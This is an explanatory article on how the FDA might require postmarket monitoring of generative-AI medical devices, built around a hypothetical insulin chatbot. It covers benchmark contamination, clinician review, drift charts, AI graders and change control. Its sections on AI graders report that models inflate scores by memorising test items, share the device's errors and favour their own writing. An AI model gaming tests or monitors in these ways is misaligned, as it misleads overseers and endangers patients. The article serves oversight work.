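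A passing score is useful only if the maker has decided what to do when the device fails. If the plan were only to "investigate", the chatbot would keep giving the same advice in the meantime. The maker could first repeat the failed cases to rule out chance, and have a clinician read them. If the decline were real, the maker could go back to an earlier version or stop the chatbot from recommending doses until the problem was fixed. For missed emergencies, it would be safer to restrict the chatbot first and investigate afterward. Existing rules on reporting malfunctions and correcting devices could also apply.

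### How a good score can become misleading

The FDA names contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as problems with public benchmarks, according to Innolitics, which had warned device makers about contamination in July 2024. Contamination means that test questions are in a model's training data. Developers train foundation models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published questions and their answers. A model can then repeat memorized answers, so its score may rise after an update even though its advice to patients is no better.

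Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination in 2024 by writing new arithmetic problems to match GSM8k, a widely used public test. Some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, and some showed signs of having partly memorized the old ones. Many of the leading models showed little sign of overfitting. The study suggests that contamination is a real risk but not a reason to dismiss every public score. It covered only school arithmetic, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in medicine.

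Keeping the test private helps, but questions can still leak. If another company hosts the foundation model, each test sends the questions to that company's servers, so the maker would need a contract that bars that company from training on them. Even without a leak, the test becomes less reliable if the maker's engineers rewrite the prompt after every test until the failed cases pass, because the score will then improve faster than the product does.

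According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether qualified independent parties could maintain the test data and run parts of the assessment. A third party could show the maker its scores and a few sample questions but keep the rest hidden. Innolitics reads the paper as open to a common exam for many devices, which would let FDA reviewers compare products. But a common exam would also give companies more reason to train their models on its questions. Keeping the questions hidden also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them.

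Another defense is to replace some of the questions regularly. If the insulin chatbot scored 97 percent on 500 old cases and 89 percent on 500 new ones, the maker would have reason to suspect memorization, though the new cases might be harder. To check, the maker could give both sets to clinicians, or to an older version of the chatbot built on a model that predates the old cases. It could also keep some questions from one test to the next, as exam boards do to make scores comparable between years.

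A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good products from better ones. In 2024, Google's Med-Gemini correctly answered 91.1 percent of the questions on MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In the same study, physicians rechecked the questions and judged 7.4 percent unfit for testing, for reasons such as missing information or a wrong answer in the key. A score near 100 percent on such a test would be suspicious, since a model would have to reproduce some of the key's mistakes. These results suggest that the exam stage of Bergman's plan would stop few leading models, so supervised practice would have to provide most of the safety.

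Saturation matters less for monitoring than for choosing between products, because a device that used to score 99 percent can still drop to 90. But if the test contains only easy cases, the device could get worse at hard ones while its score stays the same. Adding harder cases would help, as long as the maker kept enough of the old ones to compare with earlier results.

Medical knowledge changes too. The American Diabetes Association revises its standards of care every year, and a revision could make an answer in the answer key wrong. A chatbot that still followed the old advice would then outscore one that followed the new advice. Clinicians would have to check the key after each revision, and the maker would have to regrade the chatbot's stored answers against the corrected key to get a fair baseline.

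### Which conversations would clinicians read?

Clinicians review what patients actually typed, so there is no answer key to leak, and the review can reveal situations that the test doesn't cover. The main difficulty is that clinicians can read only a small share of the conversations.

The simplest method is to choose conversations at random. Suppose clinicians read 400 of the insulin chatbot's conversations and judge that eight contain harmful advice. That is 2 percent, but another random sample would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson formula, a standard method that works well for small percentages, gives a range for the true rate:

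(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of conversations reviewed (400), p is the fraction judged harmful (0.02), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.9 percent. At 100,000 conversations a month, the chatbot could be giving harmful advice in about 1,000 to 3,900 of them.

A sample of 400 is much less useful for finding rare failures. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a particular dangerous mistake, the chance that the sample includes at least one example is 1 − 0.999^400, or 33 percent. The reviewers would probably miss the mistake, even though the chatbot made it about 100 times that month. If they read 400 new conversations every month, their chance of seeing it at least once would reach 91 percent after six months, by which time the chatbot would have made it about 600 times.

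The maker can improve its odds of finding dangerous mistakes by sampling more heavily from conversations where harm is more likely. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations mention vomiting, pregnancy, kidney disease or a very high or low glucose reading. If all 100 dangerous mistakes are in this group, 2 percent of its conversations contain one. A random sample of 200 conversations from the group would then have a 98 percent chance of including at least one dangerous mistake. The Friday-night conversation about vomiting would be in this group and have a 1-in-25 chance of selection, compared with 1 in 250 in a random sample of all conversations.

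The maker would still need to review some of the other 95,000 conversations, because its list of warning signs will be incomplete. It would also have to weight the results. Suppose reviewers find harmful advice in 12 of 200 high-risk conversations and 2 of 200 others. The raw total is 14 out of 400, or 3.5 percent. But the high-risk group makes up only 5 percent of all conversations, so the estimated overall rate is:

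0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.25%

A maker that published the raw figure would make its product look almost three times as dangerous as it is. Risk-weighted sampling is better for finding dangerous cases than for measuring how common they are. In this example, it also gives a slightly less precise overall rate than a random sample of 400 would, because only half of the reviews cover the conversations that most patients have.

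### How would reviewers score them?

Reviewers need a rubric because, without one, even careful reviewers may grade different things. For the insulin chatbot, the rubric could cover whether the dose was right for the facts the patient gave, whether the chatbot asked for missing facts, whether it recognized an emergency, and how severe the worst likely harm would be if the patient followed the advice. Reviewers should read the whole conversation, since a reply that looks reasonable on its own may ignore something the patient said earlier.

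Clinicians may judge the advice more harshly if they know that the patient ended up in intensive care. They might also be kinder to a new version if they know that the company hopes to keep it. To reduce bias, the maker should hide the outcome, the software version, and which conversations came from the high-risk group. Complete blinding may be impossible, because an experienced reviewer could recognize a version by its style.

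Reviewers will still disagree, and harmful replies are rare enough that percent agreement, the usual measure, can be misleading. Suppose two clinicians read the same 400 conversations and each marks eight as harmful, but they agree on only four of the eight. They gave the same verdict on 98 percent of the conversations (392), but 388 of those were conversations that neither marked as harmful.

Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 if the reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they agree every time. If each reviewer marks 2 percent as harmful, chance alone would give 96.08 percent agreement, so:

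kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

The way the maker settles disagreements between reviewers can affect the result as much as a real change in the chatbot. The rate of harmful advice is 1 percent if the maker counts only the conversations that both reviewers marked, but 3 percent if it counts those that either reviewer marked. A third clinician could decide the disputed cases, but the maker should choose how to settle disagreements before the review starts.

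Older research on medical errors suggests that such disagreement is normal. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, physicians reviewed records from New York hospitals. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on whether treatment had injured the patient but only 0.24 on whether negligence was to blame. Reviewers of a chatbot may also find it easier to agree that a dose was too high than that the reply was unacceptable.

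### How good is good enough?

A rate of harmful advice means little without a standard to compare it with. The FDA suggests comparing the device either with what a group of qualified clinicians agrees is proper care or with "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026).

A panel of experts agrees on what a good answer would have been, and reviewers count how often the device's answers are worse. This method suits questions such as whether a patient needed urgent care. But it is expensive, and a panel can set a stricter standard than ordinary medical practice because its members have time to discuss each case.

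For the median-clinician standard, the maker would ask several clinicians to answer the same messages, mix their replies with the chatbot's, and have blinded reviewers grade them all. Suppose the median clinician gives harmful advice 3 percent of the time and the chatbot 2 percent. The chatbot would pass, although it would fail a panel review if the maker had set a limit of 1 percent. The result depends just as much on which clinicians the maker chooses. Diabetes specialists might give harmful advice only 1 percent of the time, and the chatbot would then fail. The FDA acknowledges the question of whether to compare devices with generalists or specialists.

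The median clinician is a weak standard for some errors. A clinician who gives bad advice by message may notice a worrying lab result the next day and call the patient, while the chatbot may have no chance to correct its advice. A fixed limit on missed emergencies, set by a panel, seems safer. The median clinician is a reasonable comparison for how clearly the chatbot explains insulin.

The FDA suggests that when a clinician checks the device's output before it reaches the patient, the right comparison may be the performance of the clinician and the device together. Reviewers would then need to see both the device's draft and what the clinician did with it. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, told Craven that asking busy clinicians to audit every output "is not realistic or sustainable long term." Separate reviewers could read a sample of outputs to show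 how many errors the clinicians miss.

### What reviews of AI advice in real clinics have found

Evidence from regulated products is scarce. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators outside the United States had approved only two devices based on large language models by May 2025, one in the European Union and one in the United Kingdom. The most useful figures come from clinics in Kenya.

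Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters there, or 7.8 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson confidence interval of about 6.6 to 9.3 percent. The interval would be wider if mistakes were concentrated in a few clinics. It also accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so a stricter or more lenient group of reviewers could have produced a rate outside it.

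In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues instead had independent physicians rate patient visits for errors at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, also in Kenya. Clinicians who had an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than clinicians who did not. OpenAI supplied the underlying model and was a partner in the study, so it had an interest in the result.

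Reading the AI's advice shows the maker which mistakes to fix. Comparing visits with and without the tool shows whether clinicians do better work with it, and they may even when some of its advice is dangerous. Reading the advice is closer to the FDA's description of clinician review, and it doesn't require a comparison group.

### What each method would catch

For the insulin chatbot, the two methods would detect different problems:

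| Problem | Re-benchmarking | Clinician review |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model and it begins to confuse glucose units | Likely to catch it at the next test, if the test includes units | May miss it, if few patients use the other unit |
| A rare failure in a known type of emergency | Can catch it with hundreds of cases of that type | Likely to miss it in a small random sample |
| Patients begin asking about a drug that is not in the test | Misses it | Can catch it, if enough patients ask |
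| The model has memorized the test | Misses it, unless some questions are new | Unaffected, because the conversations are new |
| Dosing guidelines change | Misses it until someone corrects the key | Can catch it, if reviewers know the new guidelines |
| A patient leaves out an important symptom | Can test whether the chatbot asks about it | Can see that the chatbot didn't ask, but not what the patient left out |
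| A patient follows the advice and is injured | Misses it | Misses it, unless the patient comes back and says so |

A maker could also use each method to improve the other. When reviewers find a harmful reply, the maker can remove the identifying details, write variations of the conversation and add them to the benchmark. If a review had turned up the Friday-night exchange, later versions of the chatbot would have been tested on whether they recognized vomiting with very high glucose when it was described in dozens of ways. The maker should hide some of the variations from its engineers, who might otherwise fix only the exact wording in the test.

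## How can drift be detected, and can an AI system do the checking?

Re-benchmarking and clinician review both produce a series of numbers that vary by chance even if the device stays the same. Drift monitoring, the third component in the FDA's paper, is a way to detect changes that are too large or too persistent to be chance. It can also use data that no clinician has graded, such as the wording of patients' messages or how often the chatbot sends people to the hospital.

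### Three kinds of drift

First, the inputs can change. If the maker of the insulin chatbot advertises to people who use insulin pumps, the chatbot will get questions unlike those it was tested on. It may still answer the older kinds of question as well as before.

The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change, which researchers call concept drift. Suppose a company recalibrates its popular glucose sensor so that it reads 15 mg/dL lower. Patients type the same kinds of messages, but a reading of 180 now means what 195 used to mean, so the right dose may differ. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* notes that such changes can be abrupt, as when a new treatment alters outcomes, or gradual.

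Finally, the device itself can change. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term "service drift" for changes in a hosted model's behavior after its provider updates it without notice. Service drift can occur even on tasks whose correct answers never change.

Re-benchmarking can reveal service drift but would miss the other two kinds. Mistaking one kind of drift for another can make matters worse. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026) cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues on models that estimate the probability of disease. Developers who confuse a change in the inputs with a change in how common the disease is may recalibrate the model wrongly, making its probabilities less accurate.

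### Why monitoring the inputs is not enough

The most direct way to find harmful drift is to track the device's errors. This requires cases with known correct answers, so *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that it is better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring. The maker can also monitor the device's inputs, which are available immediately and don't need grading. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) recommends this when grading is too expensive. Its experiments, which included chest X-rays from the emergence of COVID-19, showed that a model's performance did not reliably indicate whether its data had drifted.

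A change in the data is also a poor guide to whether performance has fallen. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) distinguishes a change that a statistical test can detect, a change in information the model uses, and a change that makes its results worse. If a phone update led thousands of patients to dictate their messages instead of typing them, the text would look very different, but the chatbot's doses might be just as good. In that case, an alarm would waste the reviewers' time. After the sensor recalibration, the messages would look much the same while the doses became less safe.

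### How a cumulative sum chart works

Whatever the maker measures, it needs a rule for deciding when to investigate. One widely used rule is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page developed for factories in the 1950s. It adds up small deviations until they amount to something:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Suppose clinicians grade 200 of the chatbot's conversations every week and normally find harmful advice in about four, or 2 percent. In the formula, x_t is the number of such conversations they find in week t, and S_t is the running total, which starts at zero.

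The reference value, k, is the amount the maker subtracts each week. It usually lies halfway between the normal level and the level the maker wants to detect. If the maker wants to detect a rise from four harmful conversations to six (3 percent), k would be 5. In most normal weeks the count is 5 or less, so the total falls or stays the same. The maximum in the formula keeps the total from going below zero. Otherwise, a long run of good weeks could hide a later run of bad ones.

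The threshold, h, is the level the total must exceed before there is an alarm. A common default is four standard deviations. The weekly count has a standard deviation of about 2, so h would be 8. Here is an invented series in which the chatbot gets worse from week 5:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations (x_t) | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
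| Running total (S_t) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The alarm comes in week 9, when the total reaches 9. A simpler rule that flags any week more than three standard deviations above normal would have missed the change, because it requires a count above 10 and no week had one.

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. If the weekly counts vary only by chance around the true rate, the average waits in this example are roughly:

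| Threshold (h) | Time to a false alarm, if the rate stays at 2% | Time to a true alarm, if the rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 8 | 5 years | 9 weeks |

Larger changes show up sooner. With a threshold of 8, a jump to 5 percent would trigger an alarm in a little over two weeks on average. Patients remain exposed to the worse advice until the alarm, but the maker could shorten the wait by grading more conversations.

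The maker can check for drift after every conversation instead of waiting for the end of the week. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, which is about monitoring surgeons, describes a version for yes-or-no outcomes that updates after every case. If θ0 is the normal rate of harm and θ1 is the rate to detect, each harmful conversation adds log(θ1/θ0) to the total and each acceptable one adds log((1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0)), which is negative. If θ0 is 2 percent and θ1 is 3 percent, a harmful conversation adds 0.405 and an acceptable one subtracts 0.010, so about 40 acceptable conversations cancel out a harmful one.

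Either version needs a period when the device is working normally, to establish the usual rate. If the chatbot was already giving bad advice then, the chart would count it as normal. An alarm also does not identify the cause. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) says hospitals should work with the model's developer, IT staff and statisticians to find out what went wrong.

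### What studies of medical AI have found

The FDA has a research program on monitoring AI devices, and its scientists have tested these charts on medical images. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) simulated a fall in a model's performance score from 0.86 to 0.83. The score's normal day-to-day standard deviation was 0.05. With sensitive settings, the chart detected the fall after an average of 26.5 days, and false alarms came about 404 days apart. With the strictest settings, false alarms were more than 60,000 days apart, but detection took 424 days.

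They then applied the chart to software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, using 100 exams a day. Partway through, they began filtering visual noise out of the images, as a clinic might start to do. The share of cancer-free exams that the software correctly cleared rose from 83.7 to 87.6 percent. The chart detected the change in about three days, with false alarms about 285 days apart. The researchers did not monitor missed cancers because the data contained too few, so the software could have been missing more cancers while this measure improved. A chatbot's maker would have the same difficulty with rare emergencies.

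Their newer study, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), avoids the need for correct answers by tracking the share of exams that the software classified as negative, whether or not it was right. When the drift was 1.5 times the measure's standard deviation, the chart detected it within five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. Prathapan has also presented an FDA tool, AIM-CU, that calculates the chart's settings from the false alarm rate a user will accept and estimates the resulting detection delay.

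Results across many diseases are less encouraging. *KAISEN* (2026) tested models that predict patients' risk of 16 diseases, with three runs for each disease. Each run was divided into 40 time windows, and the researchers introduced a shift partway through:

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Average delay, in windows | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 |
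| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 |

Doubling the threshold removed most of the false alarms and lost only three detections. But even the most sensitive setting missed seven of the 48 shifts, and the average delay excludes those.

All these shifts were artificial. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Without data on the patients' outcomes, its system detected shifts due to changes in demographics, laboratory tests, hospital type and where patients were admitted from. Updating the model when the system detected drift improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

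A trial run at two UK National Health Service (NHS) trusts shows some of the practical problems. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran stored chest X-rays through two commercial AI products. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. At the first trust, the platform flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, mostly because of real problems such as poor positioning. Charts of the products' findings gave four drift signals, although neither company had updated its product. Some of these signals may have been due to chance, because each chart had about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the researchers ran many charts without correcting for how many they ran. They could not repeat these analyses for the second trust because the platform had deleted the raw data after 30 days.

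Luis and colleagues also monitored the people using the AI. At the second trust, four radiology trainees initially agreed with it about 70 percent of the time, and their agreement rose over ten sessions. They may have been learning when to trust the AI, or have stopped checking it carefully. The researchers could not tell which because they did not have the correct diagnoses.

### Adapting the chart to conversations

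The maker has to convert conversations into numbers before it can chart them. One way is to use an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent what a piece of text or an image is about. The maker could average the embeddings of its premarket test conversations, measure how similar each new conversation is to that average, and chart the daily result. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

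FDA researchers tried this with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024). They simulated a clinic whose CT software expects cross-sectional slices of the body. When the share of slices from other angles rose from at most 1 percent to between 3 and 5 percent, the control chart detected the change within two days. In another test, the chart quickly detected children's X-rays mixed in with adults', but it also gave false alarms before the change.

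The results depended heavily on the choice of embedding. With one type, the system recognized only 1.4 percent of the individual CT slices from the wrong angle. With another, from a model trained on labeled examples of the different angles, it recognized 98.5 percent. A chatbot's maker may not have such examples, because it doesn't know in advance what unfamiliar messages will look like. Embeddings can also miss small but important changes. "Take 4 units" and "take 14 units" are about the same subject, so their embeddings may be nearly identical.

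It may be more useful for the maker to chart what the chatbot does, such as how often it refuses to answer, recommends a dose or sends someone to the hospital. A fall in emergency referrals might mean that the chatbot is missing emergencies, or just that fewer sick people are using it. Luis and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing the AI's findings with what it would normally report for patients of the same age and sex. The chatbot's maker could compare referral rates among patients who report similar glucose readings and symptoms.

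The maker could look for changes in the device itself by asking it the same questions repeatedly. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026) used a fixed set of forced-choice questions on sensitive subjects. ChatGPT 5.4 gave the same answer every time a question was repeated, which would make a later change easy to spot. But the study covered only one session, so it did not show that the method detects a real update.

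None of these measures shows directly whether the advice was harmful. For that, someone or something has to grade the conversations.

### Can an AI system grade the conversations?

The "machine-based supervisory agents" in Question 20 are automated graders that could take on much of this work. Innolitics suggests that a company could have people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then use those annotations to train a language model to judge the rest.

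Studies of how well such graders agree with clinicians have had mixed results. In 2025, Emma Croxford and colleagues had language models score summaries of medical records. The best grader's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with those of human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the same year, Stanford's MedHELM project had a panel of language models rate answers to a range of medical tasks. The panel's ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with clinicians' ratings, but the clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with one another, which limits how closely any grader could agree with them.

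OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is closer to the insulin chatbot because it consists of health conversations. GPT-4.1 judged whether replies met criteria that physicians had agreed on, and in five of seven subject areas its verdicts matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician's did. However, OpenAI was testing its own model, and the grader had specific criteria to apply. AI graders have done worse when asked only which of two answers is better. In a study by Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues, experts agreed with the AI's choice 68 percent of the time in dietetics and 64 percent in mental health, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing.

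The models used as graders in these studies are now old, and newer ones may do better. But, as with human reviewers, high overall agreement means little when harmful advice is rare. If 2 percent of conversations contain harmful advice, a grader that approved everything would still agree with a perfect reviewer 98 percent of the time. The maker needs to know the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable conversations it leaves alone.

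### Where automated graders fail

A grader may make the same mistakes as the device. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. If the insulin chatbot mistook the woman's vomiting on Friday night for a stomach bug, another model might well rate that explanation as reasonable. Buying the grader from a different company would therefore help less than it seems to.

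Graders can also give higher scores to writing that resembles their own. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models rated their own summaries higher than human judges did. The better a model was at recognizing its own writing, the stronger this bias tended to be. If the maker used the same model for the chatbot and the grader, the scores might be too generous. A change in the chatbot's style could also look like a change in safety.

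The grader can drift too, especially if another company hosts it. If an update made it stricter, the maker would see more flagged conversations even though the chatbot had not changed. To tell grader drift from chatbot drift, the maker could keep the grader on one version and regularly have it regrade a set of old conversations that clinicians have already judged. Any change in those scores would have to come from the grader.

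### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the maker knows how often the grader is wrong, it can estimate the true rate of harmful conversations. The grader flags some harmful conversations correctly and some acceptable ones by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

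Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and flags 6 percent of conversations. The estimated true rate is:

(0.06 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3%

Out of 100,000 conversations, about 1,333 would be harmful. The grader would flag 1,067 of these and miss 267. It would also flag about 4,933 acceptable conversations, so fewer than one in five of its 6,000 flags would be correct.

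The estimate depends heavily on specificity, because nearly all the conversations are acceptable. If the true specificity were 96 percent, the same 6 percent flag rate would imply a harm rate of 2.6 percent. If it were 94 percent, the estimate would be zero. A ten-point error in sensitivity matters much less, leaving the estimate between about 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

In this example, a small drift in the grader could also mislead the maker. If the grader's specificity fell from 95 to 94 percent and the chatbot stayed the same, the grader would flag about 7 percent of conversations. A maker that still used the old specificity would conclude that the rate of harm had doubled.

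### How much human checking would remain?

Clinicians would have to judge about 1,800 acceptable conversations to measure a specificity of 95 percent to within one point. Measuring sensitivity is harder because harmful conversations are rare. If 1.3 percent of conversations were harmful, clinicians would have to read about 3,750 random conversations to find 50 harmful ones, and those 50 would measure sensitivity only to within about 11 points. The maker could add cases that clinicians have written or found in earlier reviews, but a grader may do better on those than on new kinds of failure.

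Clinicians would need to check conversations the grader approved as well as those it flagged, because reading only the flagged ones would reveal its false alarms but none of its misses. In the example, about 1 in 350 approved conversations is harmful, so a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one harmful conversation on average. Sampling more heavily from high-risk conversations would help, as it does in clinician review. The clinicians should not see the grader's verdict before reaching their own, since it could influence them.

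The maker would have to keep checking the grader, because the correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate as when clinicians tested it, and drift can change that rate. If patients start asking about a new drug, for example, both the chatbot and the grader may be wrong about it. The maker would also have to repeat the full test whenever it changed the grader or the chatbot. In 2024, Innolitics proposed acceptance rates above 95 percent for its own grader. Those rates would be a weak standard on their own, because a grader could meet them while missing most of the rare dangerous replies.

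The FDA suggested that expert graders be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, which would rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest. An independent grader could still make the same mistakes as the chatbot, so the maker should also test the grader on errors the chatbot is known to make. As with a benchmark, the maker should hide the grader's instructions and some of the test conversations from the engineers who improve the chatbot.

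An imperfect grader is useful for choosing which conversations clinicians read. In this example, they would expect to find about five harmful conversations among 400 chosen at random, and about 71 among 400 that the grader had flagged. The grader's scores are much less useful as evidence of safety, because an error of one percentage point in its specificity can double the estimated rate of harm or reduce it to zero. A maker that wanted the FDA to rely on those scores would still need clinicians to grade thousands of conversations, and to keep doing so as the product and its users changed.

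## What should happen when the device or its underlying model changes?

Monitoring is useful only if the maker can act on the results, and most remedies involve changing the device. The maker might edit the prompt, switch to another model or go back to an earlier version. Change control is the set of rules for which changes a maker can document in its own files and which need the FDA's authorization first. These rules must also cover changes that the maker did not choose.

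### What can change, and who starts it

The insulin chatbot has at least six parts that can change separately:

| Part | Who usually starts the change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The supplier, or the device maker if it retrains the model | A new version confuses two units of glucose |
| Prompt | The device maker | An instruction to be brief removes a warning |
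| Documents the chatbot looks up | The device maker, often after a guideline changes | Old and new dosing tables conflict |
| Guardrails, such as filters that block replies | Either company | A stricter filter blocks advice about an insulin overdose |
| Connected tools | The tool's owner | A glucose sensor's data feed changes format |
| Servers that run the model | Whoever operates them | A fault makes some answers worse |

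The supplier also controls features that seem minor. Hall Render notes that a foundation model may influence which requests a device refuses and how it formats its output. If the chatbot's software finds the dose by looking for a phrase like "4 units", and a new model writes "four units" instead, the app might show the patient no dose.

Server faults can make a model's answers worse even when the model itself stays the same. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had intermittently worsened its Claude models' answers since August, although customers had been requesting the same model version throughout. One fault sent requests to the wrong group of servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

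### When a change needs the FDA's permission

The maker of a device cleared through a 510(k) needs a new one if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, the FDA breaks this test into smaller questions. The maker can document a change and proceed if it only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the device to the specifications of the most recently cleared version. The maker will probably need a new submission if the change creates a new risk of significant harm, alters a safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job. Devices with premarket approval have a parallel system of supplements.

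The maker has to compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version, not last month's. Ten small prompt edits are therefore assessed together, which gives some protection against gradual change, but only if someone at the company keeps track of their combined effect.

These rules can be awkward when the change is a repair. Suppose clinicians discover that the chatbot tells patients with very high glucose and vomiting to rest at home. The maker could correct this with one sentence in the prompt, but the change would alter a safeguard against serious harm, which suggests that it needs a new 510(k). If the cleared specifications already required the chatbot to recognize this emergency, the maker could argue that it is only restoring them. Otherwise, the maker might have to turn off dose recommendations while it waits for a decision.

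The maker decides whether to file by assessing what a change *could* do, and then uses testing to check that assessment, so a good test result does not remove the duty to file.

### Quality rules and the problem of drift

Changes the FDA doesn't review must still go through the maker's quality system. Since February 2026, the agency's Quality Management System Regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device companies. Before putting a design change into use, the maker must review and approve it, verify that the device still meets its specifications and, where appropriate, validate that it still meets users' needs.

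The standard also covers purchased components. Where applicable, the maker must have a written agreement that the supplier will notify it before making a change that affects whether the component meets the maker's requirements. Once the maker learns of a change, it must determine whether the change affects the device. A notice clause for foundation models would therefore extend an ordinary practice in device manufacturing, though AI companies are less used to such clauses than suppliers of screws or batteries.

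All these duties start when someone makes a change or learns of one, so drift like that from the recalibrated glucose sensor would not trigger new tests. Lenz points out this gap and suggests that the FDA may need to update the regulation.

AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, opposed new monitoring rules in its comments on the FDA's 2025 docket. According to MedTech Dive, it said the quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for validating designs and for surveillance after sale, and warned that duplicative requirements could undermine safety and innovation. ISO 13485 requires makers to collect and analyze feedback once a product is in use, but it sets no timetable for retesting. Feedback could also miss a problem, because a patient whose doses had become slightly too low might never complain. AdvaMed is right that a maker could run a good monitoring program under the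 existing rules, but Lenz argues that a maker could also comply without one.

The FDA may be able to close part of the gap without rewriting the regulation, by using the special controls it attaches to new device types in the De Novo route. According to the FDA's transcript, agency official Jessica Paulsen gave the advisory committee an example in November 2024. The FDA had recently authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and the agency's reviewers were concerned about bias and about poor or missing input data. The special controls for this type of software now require makers to develop and carry out a plan for managing its performance after sale.

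Paulsen said the FDA could set special controls unique to generative AI devices, but that what a good monitoring plan for them would look like was an open question. These controls also would not cover some products, because a device that reaches the market by comparison with older software, as UpDoc did, comes under the older type's controls.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

Congress gave the FDA express power to authorize these plans in 2022, when it added section 515C to the device law. The section covers all kinds of devices, not only software, and the FDA has authorized plans through all three routes to market. Paulsen described three parts:

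- a description of each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically or by hand, and whether it will reach every site or only some
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with the data, statistical methods and passing scores specified beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks

Suppose the chatbot's maker wants to load revised diabetes guidelines every year. The description would identify the guidelines and the part of the software that uses them. The protocol might require that two specialists check the revised answer key and that the chatbot handle at least 96 percent of emergencies correctly. The risk assessment might cover a patient who gets advice based on the old guidelines on Monday and the new ones on Tuesday. If the revised chatbot failed its tests, the maker could not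 release it under the plan.

The maker would also have to keep the device within its intended use, so it could not use the plan to extend the chatbot from adults to children. The FDA recommends that makers update the labeling and tell users what has changed. A clinician who has learned that the chatbot is unreliable on one subject needs to know when a change may have fixed that, or has made it unreliable on another.

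The FDA's guidance on these plans also restricts which version of a device later products can be compared with. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that if a competitor cites the chatbot as its predicate, the comparison is with the chatbot as it was before any changes under its plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared that version. Otherwise, a version that no reviewer had examined could become the standard for the next product.

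A change control plan could specify the tests that a replacement foundation model must pass, even though it cannot describe a model that does not exist yet. The Innolitics speaker at the 2024 meeting called this kind of plan "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The device maker could then switch to any model that passed.

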